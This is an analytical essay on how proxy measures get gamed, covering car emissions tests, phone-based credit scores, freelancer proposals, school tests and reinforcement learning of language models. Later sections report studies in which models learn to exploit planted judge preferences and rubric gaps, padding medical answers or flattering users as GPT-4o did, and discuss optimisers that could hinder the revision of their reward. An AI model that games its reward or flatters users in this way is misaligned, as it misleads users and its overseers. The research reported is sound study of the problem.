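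In Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, the carmakers' trade association calls drivers' data from the website Spritmonitor.de "not fully representative" and describes cars' fuel meters as the only official EU source. The meters have since shown a larger gap between real-world and advertised figures than the drivers' data did. In the Commission's first sample of 600,000 cars, the gap was 24% for petrol and 18% for diesel, according to Auto Express' *Real-world car emissions and fuel economy are 20% worse than advertised figures*. Díaz and colleagues, who had meter readings from nearly 8 million cars, suspect that the gap is larger mainly because the meter data include company cars, whereas Spritmonitor.de covers mostly private ones.

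The association is still right that the meters can't show a long trend. In *Towards zero CO2 emissions*, the Commission's research centre used readings from 7.7 million cars to estimate a discrepancy of about 23% for 2023, up from 18.5% for 2021. But readings were available for only 13% of the 2023 cars and may come disproportionately from expensive models. When Díaz and colleagues weighted each model by its sales, the 2023 figure fell to 19%.

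The 8% for 2018 may have been too low. Later EU targets required percentage cuts from a starting point based on WLTP values, so carmakers stood to gain from high results during the changeover. In *Ending the cheating and collusion*, the campaign group Transport & Environment calculated that an extra 10 grams per kilometre would cancel more than half of the rule's fuel savings to 2025. If carmakers did inflate their early results, some of the later rise came from them stopping rather than from a new trick.

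The gap between official and real emissions is much larger for plug-in hybrids. Their official value depends on a formula that estimates the share of driving done on battery power. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and none on its battery. If the formula assumes 80% electric driving, the official value is 30 grams. If the owner rarely charges the car and drives only 20% of the distance on battery power, it emits 120 grams, four times as much. Díaz and colleagues found that real emissions exceeded official values by 265% for 2021 cars, 323% for 2022 cars and 401% for 2023 cars, mainly because the formula assumed too much electric driving. Because the assumed share rises with a car's electric range, a carmaker can lower the official value by fitting a bigger battery, even if the owner never plugs the car in.

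Plug-in hybrids made up 9% of new cars in 2025, according to newmobility.news' *ICCT PHEVs emit 5 times more CO2 in real world conditions* (2026). EU rules require an adjustment to the formula in 2027. Figures that end in 2023 can't show how well any later correction works.

Official emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, and real-world emissions by 15%. Excluding battery-electric and other zero-emission cars, official emissions fell by 16% and real-world emissions by only 1%. The 1% is probably too low, because Díaz and colleagues estimated the 2018 level from drivers' logs and the 2023 level from fuel meters, which show a gap between official and real-world emissions five to seven percentage points larger than the logs do. Using the same source for both years would probably show a fall several points larger, though still well short of 16%. A more realistic test thus made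 the official values more accurate without making engines much cleaner.

From 2030 the Commission may tighten a carmaker's targets if the meters show a growing discrepancy. The meter readings would then become a proxy themselves. Carmakers could improve them most obviously by making cars that burn less fuel, but they might also try to influence which cars report. Until now, garages have read many of the meters during servicing, with the owner's consent. From November 2026 new models will have to transmit their readings wirelessly, which leaves less room to select which cars report.

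### Building the cost of faking into the score

A scorer can also keep the same measurements and give less weight to those that are easy to fake. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this in Kenya, where many lenders decide how much to lend based on how applicants use their phones. Borrowers had begun to learn which habits raised their credit limits.

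The researchers could not make real loans, so they built an app that paid people according to how they used their phones. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the team recruited 1,557 adults with smartphones around Nairobi and offered them the app for about 16 weeks. The app recorded more than a thousand features of phone use, including calls, texts and battery use, but not the content of messages.

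In some weeks the app offered no reward for any particular behaviour, to measure how people normally used their phones. In others it paid them to change one randomly chosen behaviour, to measure how easily that behaviour could change. For example, it offered three Kenyan shillings for each text they sent, up to 250. Participants sent about 25 more texts a week for each cent offered per text, but called only about 0.5 more people for each cent offered per person called during working hours. Outgoing messages and calls were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to manipulate than its variability.

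The model behind the scoring rule is simple for a single behaviour. Suppose each extra unit adds $\beta$ to a person's score, and changing the behaviour by $d$ units costs $\tfrac{1}{2}cd^2$. The person does best by choosing $d = \beta/c$. With $\beta = 2$, that means a change of 20 units if $c$ is 0.1 but only half a unit if $c$ is 4. An ordinary regression chooses $\beta$ to fit people's natural behaviour $x$. The researchers' rule instead minimises the average of

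$$\left(y - \alpha - \beta\left(x + \frac{\beta}{c}\right)\right)^2,$$

where $y$ is the correct score and $\alpha$ is a constant. It therefore fits the behaviour people will show once they know what earns points.

If $c$ were the same for everybody, gaming would do no harm, because every score would rise by $\beta^2/c$ and a lower $\alpha$ would cancel the rise. It does harm when some people find it easier than others for reasons unrelated to $y$. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times easier than people at the 10th, so a high score could mean that someone deserved it or just that they were good with phones. But under Spence's condition, where the people a lender wants to find are also the ones who can change their behaviour easily, manipulation can make the score more accurate.

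In the last phase, the app offered people up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed from their phone use that they were, say, high earners or highly intelligent. The rules designed to account for manipulation were more accurate on average than those from LASSO, a standard method that selects a few predictors and ignores how hard they are to game. The researchers also varied how much participants knew about the rules. Full disclosure reduced the performance of the standard rules by 23% and of the new ones by 9.3%. The standard error of the 9.3% estimate is 4.2 percentage points, so the reduction for the new rules could plausibly be anything from 1% to 18%.

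The robust rules still relied on a weak predictor. In the 2020 version, phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in monthly income, even before anyone had a reason to manipulate it. Participants also had weeks rather than years to adapt to the rules. To anticipate later tricks, Björkegren and colleagues had focus groups look for the most effective ones, then told participants what they were. Still, an app that sends texts automatically would lower $c$, and the lender would have to estimate it again.

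The usual alternative in industry is to keep the rule secret and retrain it as people's behaviour changes. Each retraining fits the rule to the latest behaviour as if it were permanent, although the new rule will change it. In simulations by Björkegren and colleagues, this process sometimes converged slowly and sometimes did not converge at all. Allowing for manipulation in advance avoids the repeated retraining, at least while the estimates of how hard behaviour is to manipulate stay accurate.

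### Job applications after ChatGPT

Generative AI has made signals easier to produce for good and bad applicants alike, much as the earpiece app did. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a written proposal with each bid for a short project. Their sample covers about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, and they split it at the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

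In the study, a language model graded how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. The grade depended mainly on whether the worker had read the job details, understood the task and avoided stock phrases. A proposal that was almost identical to another by the same worker scored zero for tailoring. Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on a proposal usually got a higher grade, and those who put in more effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. So employers had good reason to value a tailored proposal, even though most took less than two minutes to write.

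The average proposal's grade rose from 5.2 before ChatGPT to 7.5 in the months after March 2024. Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better than average improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Afterwards, it was worth $15. The value of each point fell further, by nearly two-thirds, because grades had also become more spread out. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that had taken less time got higher grades, the reverse of the old pattern. A proposal's grade also stopped predicting whether the worker would do the job well.

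The fall in value may not be entirely due to writing becoming easier, because other things changed over the same period. For example, the average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63. To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT and then removed written proposals. In the model, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to charge more, so they lost out when employers could compare little except price.

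In this simulation, wages fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the weaker workers, and employers ended up less than 1% better off. A signal can therefore stop identifying the best people without much loss to those who relied on it. However, the simulation removes all information from proposals, while real employers still gave them some weight after ChatGPT's release.

Cui, Dias and Ye's *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) uses data from the same platform and measures how much the wording of a cover letter overlaps with the job post. After the platform introduced its AI writing tool, the correlation between this overlap and being contacted by an employer fell by about half.

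Better writing can also help employers even when it doesn't signal ability. In an experiment by Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, jobseekers who got help with the writing on their CVs were more likely to be hired, and their employers were no less satisfied. A clear CV makes skills easier to see, whereas a tailored proposal used to show that someone had put effort into applying for that particular job. Galdin and Silbert found that employers before ChatGPT paid for tailoring but not measurably for general qualities such as correct English and a professional tone. AI can therefore make tailoring less informative and clear general writing more useful.

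Since ChatGPT's release, employers on Freelancer.com seem to have given more weight to workers' reputation scores, which AI can't write. Before the release, a one-standard-deviation advantage in the score was worth as much as bidding $28 less. By 2024 it was worth $46. Workers earn the score largely by completing jobs, so good workers get it through their normal work, and it is harder to fake than a proposal. But newcomers have no such record, and 84% of the workers who applied after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the platform, up from 71% before. In Galdin and Silbert's model, reputation and workers' other visible characteristics also explained only about 3% of the differences in ability that proposals used to reveal, so reputation doesn't replace most of the information that proposals carried.

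## Making the signal broader

A freelancer's reputation score is hard to fake, but it covers only a small part of the target, giving employers little of the information they used to get from written proposals. The optimist's second premise is that each replacement signal covers more of the target than the last, so less of what people want goes unrewarded.

### Effort moves to the rewarded tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when a proxy covers only part of a job. One example is the proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking so they could teach the basic skills on the test.

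In the simplest version of the model, every task draws on the same pool of effort, and the teacher does not mind which task an hour goes to. With even the smallest bonus for basic skills, the teacher spends every hour on them. A teacher on a fixed wage has no reason to favour either task and will divide the hours as the school asks. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work without a bonus because, up to a point, they enjoy it. If the neglected task is essential, a fixed wage is better than any bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a homeowner who can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care and courtesy. If a job done without care is worth nothing, the contract should not reward punctuality, however accurately the homeowner can measure it.

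In milder cases some bonus is worthwhile. Let $B_1$ be the value to the school of an extra unit of effort on basic skills, $B_2$ the value of an extra unit on creative thinking, and $s$ the amount of effort on creative thinking that each extra unit on basic skills displaces. If test scores contain no noise, the best bonus for a unit of effort on basic skills is $B_1 - sB_2$. Suppose an extra unit of either is worth £10. The bonus should be £5 if each unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on creative thinking, and zero if it displaces a full unit. If teaching one skill makes the other easier to teach, so that $s$ is −0.5, the bonus should be £15. If teachers dislike risk, noise in the scores lowers the best bonus further.

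This supports the optimist's case for breadth. Once the school can also measure creative thinking, it can reward that too and no longer has to keep the bonus for basic skills low. Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an option that needs no new measure. One worker does the easily measured tasks and earns bonuses, while a second does the others for a fixed wage. That works only when the tasks can be separated, and a single lesson often has to teach both kinds of skill.

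### Covering three tasks, then six, then nine

How much a broader proxy helps depends on how the parts of the target combine. Suppose a job has ten tasks, the worker has ten units of effort, and the value of each task is the square root of the effort spent on it. If the proxy covers $k$ tasks, the worker spreads the effort evenly over those and ignores the rest. The values then add up to $k\sqrt{10/k}$, or $\sqrt{10k}$. The last column gives the result if the target is instead the product of the ten values.

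| Tasks the proxy covers | Sum of the ten values | Product of the ten values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 0 |
| 9 | 9.5 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

If the tasks' values are added together, the optimist is right. The gap falls from 4.5 to 2.3 to 0.5 and then closes, and the first tasks added to the proxy help most. If the values are multiplied, the gap stays at its maximum of 1 until the proxy covers the last task. Surgery is closer to this second case, because forgetting to sterilise the instruments can undo the value of nine steps performed perfectly.

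People rarely abandon a task completely. If the worker still spends a tenth of a unit on each uncovered task, the product is 0.002 with three tasks covered, 0.04 with six and 0.49 with nine. Nearly all of the improvement comes at the end, so an audit after the second round would show almost no progress. The people in charge might then abandon a series of replacements that would have worked.

A narrow proxy can also be worse than none. Suppose that on a fixed wage the worker puts in only five units of effort but spreads them over all ten tasks. The sum is then 7.1. A proxy covering three tasks yields a lower sum, and one covering five yields the same. So even in the case that favours the optimist, the first few rounds may leave people worse off than before they started measuring.

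All this assumes each round keeps the old tasks and adds new ones. If a replacement drops tasks one to three and covers four to six instead, the sum stays at 5.5.

### From multiple choice to essays in Kentucky

The school district that changed commercial tests after 1986 made something close to that kind of swap. Its mathematics scores fell when the new test arrived and then recovered. Robert Linn, one of the researchers in that study, and others in the field call this the sawtooth pattern, because a graph of scores across several test changes looks like the edge of a saw. Each drop suggests that part of the earlier gain was specific to the old test, and part of each recovery may likewise be specific to the new one. The district only replaced one multiple-choice test with another, and a broader test might have held up better.

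After a reform act in 1990, Kentucky introduced a broader assessment, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS). Education Week (1995) described it as a collection of essays, physical tasks and classwork meant to represent pupils' accomplishments better than multiple-choice questions did. Schools whose scores rose enough could win bonuses for their teachers, and the others risked sanctions.

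*Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) reported gains in every subject in elementary, middle and high schools, with the largest in reading and mathematics. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron) investigated how much of the gains was learning and how much was inflation. In fourth-grade reading, the state test showed an early gain of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, none of which appeared on the federal test.

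Teachers surveyed for *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) attributed the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to improved knowledge or skills. They also reported broad changes in how they taught, as the reformers had wanted. So the broader test may have both improved lessons and exaggerated how much students learned.

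One objection to comparisons with the federal test is that pupils should be expected to improve more on a test that matches their state's curriculum than on a generic one, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* argues about a similar dispute over Texas. This objection is weaker in Kentucky, where the law required the state test to follow the federal framework. Kentucky's discrepancy in fourth-grade reading was also unusually large, at about nine times the average found in other research. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite a study of 26 states in which gains on state tests exceeded federal ones by an average of 0.08 standard deviations between 2003 and 2005, and another that found the same average over two years in four states in the 1990s. The Kentucky figure covers one subject in one grade, and pupils may improve especially fast on an unfamiliar kind of test, but the figures provide no evidence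 that essays and practical tasks protected the scores from inflation.

By 1998 even people who wanted to keep the test had doubts about tying money to its results. A draft report obtained by Education Week (1998) said its writers would be "uncomfortable giving schools rewards and sanctions" without a change that would make teachers wait at least two more years for bonuses.

A test can be a good guide to what pupils know but become a worse one once schools are paid for the results. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 16* (2026) criticises the practice of checking first whether scores describe pupils accurately and leaving others to check the effects of accountability later. It proposes instead that test designers anticipate how people are likely to use the scores while they are designing the test.

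### Breadth against reliability

Broader measures tend to be noisier. In an hour, a pupil can answer sixty multiple-choice questions or write two essays. The essays may test more kinds of skill while sampling each one less, and the score depends heavily on whether the topics suited the pupil and on who marked the essays. Two essays are also easier to predict and rehearse than sixty varied questions.

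Suppose the target consists of ten unrelated skills of equal importance. A narrow test that measures three of them perfectly has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.3}$, or 0.55, with the target. A holistic judgement that covers all ten but contains random error has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1+v}$, where $v$ is the variance of the error divided by the variance of the target. The holistic judgement therefore ranks people better than the test as long as $v$ is below about 2.3, which means its errors can have more than twice the variance of the target.

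Random error also shrinks when several people judge the same work. If their errors are independent, the average of four markers has half the standard error of one. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the markers share, such as one for neat handwriting. Even a hundred of them would produce a consistent score that mixes quality with neatness. Pupils can learn to write neatly to raise that score, whereas random error is too unpredictable to exploit. The greatest risk of gaming in a holistic judgement therefore comes from the preferences its judges share, and adding similar judges makes the score look more trustworthy without reducing that risk.

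The same problem arises when developers use one language model to judge another's answers. The judge scores each answer, and reinforcement learning makes the other model more likely to write high-scoring ones. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known preferences in such a judge so they could tell when a model began to exploit them. The judge gave a bonus for certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular layout. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each preference on two sets of tasks, and also recorded the score without the bonus.

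The model learned to collect the bonus in six of the eight combinations, while its score excluding the bonus levelled off or fell. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with doctors' marking criteria, the original model scored 42.8. Training without a planted preference raised this to 47.4, but training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. With the other preferences that the model exploited on this test, it kept at most about a third of the gain from training without a planted preference.

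Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478 of training. It tended to start sooner when the rewarded feature was at first a reasonable sign of quality, appearing more often in good answers than in bad ones, because training on quality then reinforced the feature too. The two combinations without exploitation may only have needed more time, since answers of those kinds rarely contained the feature initially.

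### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI broadened the reward for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made the model worse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and popular with users. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

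A thumbs-down often means that something went wrong, so the new signal measured part of the intended goal. But users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes to a reward that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer two points higher than a flattering one. Two new signals each score the flattering answer three points higher, and each has a weight of 0.4. Adding either one reduces the candid answer's lead by 1.2 points, which leaves it ahead. Adding both reduces it by 2.4 points, so the three-part reward favours the flattering answer, which is the wrong one.

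Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The testers' overall impressions revealed something that the more precise measures missed. This episode doesn't show how reliable such impressions are, though, because OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt uneasy about a model that turned out to be fine. It also doesn't report how much sycophancy increased.

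OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking releases on qualitative grounds even when the metrics look good. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, acknowledged that no single default personality can suit all of the 500 million people who use ChatGPT each week. More tests won't remove this difficulty, so a rating averaged over all users may not describe what any particular one needs.

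### Checklists for every question

Developers can also broaden a reward by scoring each answer against a rubric, a checklist written for each question. A judge marks every criterion as met or not met, and the reward is usually the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. For a medical question, the criteria might be that the answer recommends seeing a doctor, names the likely cause and lists the warning signs.

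Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two ways this can fail. The judge can misapply the rubric, or the rubric can leave something out. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. At intervals, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had just begun to credit a panel of three more capable models unanimously rejected.

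With the weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. They credited answers that met only part of a criterion, implied the required point without stating it, or were merely on the right topic. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

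A better judge therefore helped a lot, but it could only apply the rubric it had. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

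Models trained on a rubric may neglect whatever it leaves out, much as some teachers neglect whatever a test leaves out. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were true or on leaving something out. Over training, the share of the first kind of criterion that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell slightly. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it might mislead. A longer rubric may therefore add more criteria for what to include and still miss ways an answer can mislead.

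The evidence that this imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. The researchers also ran each training set-up once, and all the judges were language models, which may share preferences of their own.

### Adding up the criteria or requiring them together

A rubric that adds up points assumes that doing well on some criteria can make up for failing others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether this is part of the problem in medicine, where good advice on diet can't make up for failing to send someone to hospital. It measures rubric coverage as the share of a question's detailed criteria that an answer meets. It measures appropriateness using a separate set of criteria that doctors agreed on and that were not used in training.

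Training Qwen3-4B on summed criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. One of these was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

The researchers then grouped the criteria without rewording them and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. Having the judge give one overall score for the whole list recovered nearly 40%. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length was not the main problem.

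Grouping criteria changes how much the model gains from improving on each one, and the largest gain comes from the criterion it meets least often. Suppose a model meets two criteria 90% of the time and a third, harder one 10% of the time. If each is worth one point and the points add up, improving any of them by ten percentage points raises the expected reward by 0.1. If the answer instead gets three points for meeting all three and none otherwise, and success on each is independent, the same improvement adds only 0.027 for an easy criterion but 0.243 for the hard one.

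A fuller version of the method also gives each group a condition that cancels its points, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness. Both scores were better than with summed criteria, but appropriateness was still 17 points below the original model's. This may be partly because points still add up across groups, so a model can make up for missing one group with points from another.

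Outside medicine, summed rubrics sometimes worked well. In writing, two judges who saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained model's answers to the original's, and in dialogue they preferred them more often than not. Summing may suit writing better because a strong part of an essay can make up for a weak one, as when a vivid description offsets a dull opening, whereas one bad part of medical advice can ruin the whole answer.

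### Finding the missing criteria

Some researchers have tried to make rubrics cover more. The crudest option is a single general rubric for all questions, and *DR Tulu* (2025) cites several studies in which models exploited the judge's biases under such a rubric. Rubrics written for each question are more specific, but if they are fixed, they can't adapt to behaviour that appears only during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that compares pairs of answers during training and adds criteria for whatever the rubric doesn't cover. This method beat training on fixed human-written rubrics by up to eight percentage points on general tests.

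*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the rubric before training starts. A rubric for a question about the capital of France might check only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia would get full marks. One language model tries to write a bad answer that satisfies the whole rubric, and another revises the rubric to catch it. The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 71% to 74% for other methods of adding or refining criteria. Models trained on the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

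Extra criteria helped, especially when they came from a search for loopholes. Yang and colleagues describe the rubric as converging, but their procedure stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three consecutive rounds produce no accepted change. It can therefore stop because the attacking model cannot find more loopholes, even though a more capable model might.

A rubric can even work better when each round of marking covers less of it. In *Rubric Dropout*, a separate team, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that a model couldn't count on the same trick working every time. In New York, by contrast, teachers knew what to drill because the questions were similar every year. With the full rubric, a stronger judge's score for the medical answers peaked at 31.2% and then averaged 28.2% late in training, while the training judge's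 score climbed to 72%. Leaving out about half of the criteria raised the late average to 30.1%. In science, the late average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%.

The peak scores hardly changed, so randomly omitting criteria mostly slowed the decline that followed. By the end of training, the science model trained on the full rubric had fallen 21.5 points from its best score, and the one trained on about half of the criteria at a time had still fallen 16.4.

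## Choosing the next proxy by looking at the target

Leaving out criteria at random slows the damage even when no one knows where it is. Designers who could see how training affected everything they cared about could do better by repeatedly changing the reward to favour whatever training was harming most. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove that, under strong assumptions, a sequence of proxies chosen this way can reach the goal exactly.

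### Why a fixed, incomplete proxy does harm

In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each. The attributes compete for limited resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. The person can act only through a robot, which stands for any AI system. When telling the robot what to maximise, the person can mention only some of the attributes.

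Their example is a system that recommends posts and videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and because users have limited attention, the squares of the four values can total at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each value is 5.

Suppose revenue and engagement both start at 2, diversity at 6 and well-being at 7, which gives a utility of 17, and no value can fall below zero. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. At first this helps, because those two values are low and the system can raise them with only small losses in the other two. If diversity and well-being shrink in proportion, utility climbs to almost 20. It falls back to 17 once they have lost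 three-quarters of their value and ends at 14.1, with revenue and engagement at 7.07 and the other two at zero. Maximising any other pair would have led to the same final utility.

Theorem 2 states when every fixed proxy that omits something eventually does harm. Let $s$ be a state of the world, $U(s)$ its utility and $C(s) \le 0$ the resource limit. For every utility level $u$, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \text{ and } U(s) \ge u\}$$

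must be compact. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or worse than $u$. This usually holds when each further gain in an attribute is worth less or costs more than the last. It fails if a point of revenue always costs exactly one point of diversity, because the system could then trade one for the other forever without lowering the total.

The theorem also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If something kept diversity and well-being from dropping below 3, maximising revenue and engagement would end at 18.8, which is better than the start. When both conditions hold, the loss can be arbitrarily large. The recommender example can't show losses that large, because under the rule about squares a value below zero uses up resources again.

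### Changing the proxy as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person review the world at regular intervals and either keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. They show in Proposition 3 that, without further assumptions, switching the robot off at once gives the best guaranteed result. The robot only has to raise its proxy, so however short the interval, it could add 0.01 to revenue and wipe out all 6 points of diversity before the next review.

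The prospects improve if the robot is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted attribute only when it needs the resources for a listed one. The person can then choose attributes by their *sensitivity*, which is how much utility an attribute adds for each extra unit of resources:

$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

In the recommender example this equals $1/(2s_i)$, so the attributes with the lowest values are the most sensitive. Moving one of the 100 units from well-being to revenue lowers well-being from 7 to 6.93 and raises revenue from 2 to 2.24. By Theorem 3, if the proxy lists the most sensitive attributes, any small rise in the proxy also raises utility. By Proposition 4, utility keeps rising over repeated steps as long as the robot can't move far between reviews and the person chooses the most sensitive attributes afresh each time.

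This process can stall, however. While the proxy lists revenue and engagement, the robot might take resources only from diversity. Revenue, engagement and diversity then all reach 4.1, while well-being stays at 7. Utility is 19.4, and the three attributes at 4.1 tie for most sensitive, but the proxy can list only two. Whichever two the person lists, the robot might take resources from the third, so the guarantee no longer holds, and a gap of 0.6 remains.

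Proposition 5 obtains the optimum by also assuming that the robot leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. The proxy now lists the most and least sensitive attributes, so the robot has to move resources from one to the other.

| Round | In the proxy | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 17 |
| 1 | Revenue, well-being | 5.48 | 2 | 6 | 5.48 | 18.95 |
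| 2 | Engagement, diversity | 5.48 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.90 |
| 3 | Revenue, engagement | 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 5.48 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity, well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Each proxy in this sequence covers at most half of what the designers want, and the second drops everything the first rewarded. The gains still accumulate because the robot leaves alone whatever the proxy no longer rewards.

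Without that restraint, the same method of choosing proxies produces a cycle. The first proxy would drive engagement and diversity to zero and leave utility at 14.1. Suppose the person then lists revenue and engagement, because engagement is now badly neglected. As engagement rises and well-being falls, utility may recover to 17.1, but it returns to 14.1 when well-being reaches zero. Every later pair would also end at 14.1.

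In the proof of Proposition 5, utility rises from round to round but can't exceed the best attainable value, so it must converge. At the limit, all sensitivities must be equal, or another pair could still improve utility. Equal sensitivities mark the best possible state only because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that $U$ is concave and $C$ convex, which leaves no lower peak where the process could get stuck.

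### The conditions in practice

Convergence therefore needs four things:

- The person choosing the proxy sees the true state and knows what matters most.
- The world changes slowly compared with the time between reviews.
- Attributes outside the proxy stay untouched.
- The optimiser does not obstruct revision.

The first condition is the most troublesome because the designers of the recommender started with a proxy when they couldn't measure community well-being, yet they need its value in every round to work out its sensitivity. In the model, the person can see everything but can't put it all into the instructions. That might describe a manager who understands the whole job but can give staff only two priorities a month, but it doesn't describe OpenAI's release of the flattering version of GPT-4o, where none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy.

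Misjudging which attribute is most sensitive only slows progress, because any pair with unequal sensitivities still yields an improvement if the robot leaves the other attributes alone. It is more serious to misjudge how much each attribute is worth. If the designers wrongly count revenue double, the same procedure settles with revenue at 7.6 and the other three attributes at 3.8. Utility stays at 18.9, and the designers have no reason to look further because they believe they have reached the best possible state.

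How slow the change has to be depends on what happens between reviews, not on how much time passes. OpenAI began to withdraw its update within days, but millions of people were already using it. European regulators let the discrepancy in car emissions grow for about 15 years before changing the laboratory test. In the experiments with planted preferences, even a review every hundred training steps would sometimes have come too late. Speed matters less if the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, because any rise in the proxy is then an equal rise in utility.

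Few optimisers leave omitted attributes alone, though, because, as in the multitask problem, they take resources from those attributes to improve the measured ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a large and partly unknown set of attributes. Minimum standards can protect only the attributes people have thought of, such as the number of calls an agent takes.

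The fourth condition is easier to meet with a simple program than with people whose income depends on the measure. Carmakers, for example, had a reason to inflate the early emissions results that would determine their later targets. An optimiser that can influence the information used to revise a proxy doesn't have to block the revision.

### When every approved update makes things worse

A reviewer can inspect every step and still miss a steady loss. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that propose changes to themselves and an automated check that accepts or rejects each change. The check counts only the tasks a program solves within a time limit, while the true score also counts those it would eventually solve.

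Their Proposition 2 gives a series of updates, each of which raises the checked score and lowers the true score. With ten tasks, the series runs as follows.

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Failed | Checked score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Update 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Update 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Update 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
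| Update 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Update 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update makes one slow success fast and turns another into a failure. With $2k$ tasks, the checked score rises from 0 to $k$ while the true score falls from $2k$ to $k$, without any attempt to deceive the check.

By the end, the check is perfectly accurate, since both scores are 5. Someone who watched only the difference between the measure and the truth would have seen it shrink from 10 to 0 and missed that the program lost half of its ability. A measure can therefore come to agree with the target because the target's score has fallen.

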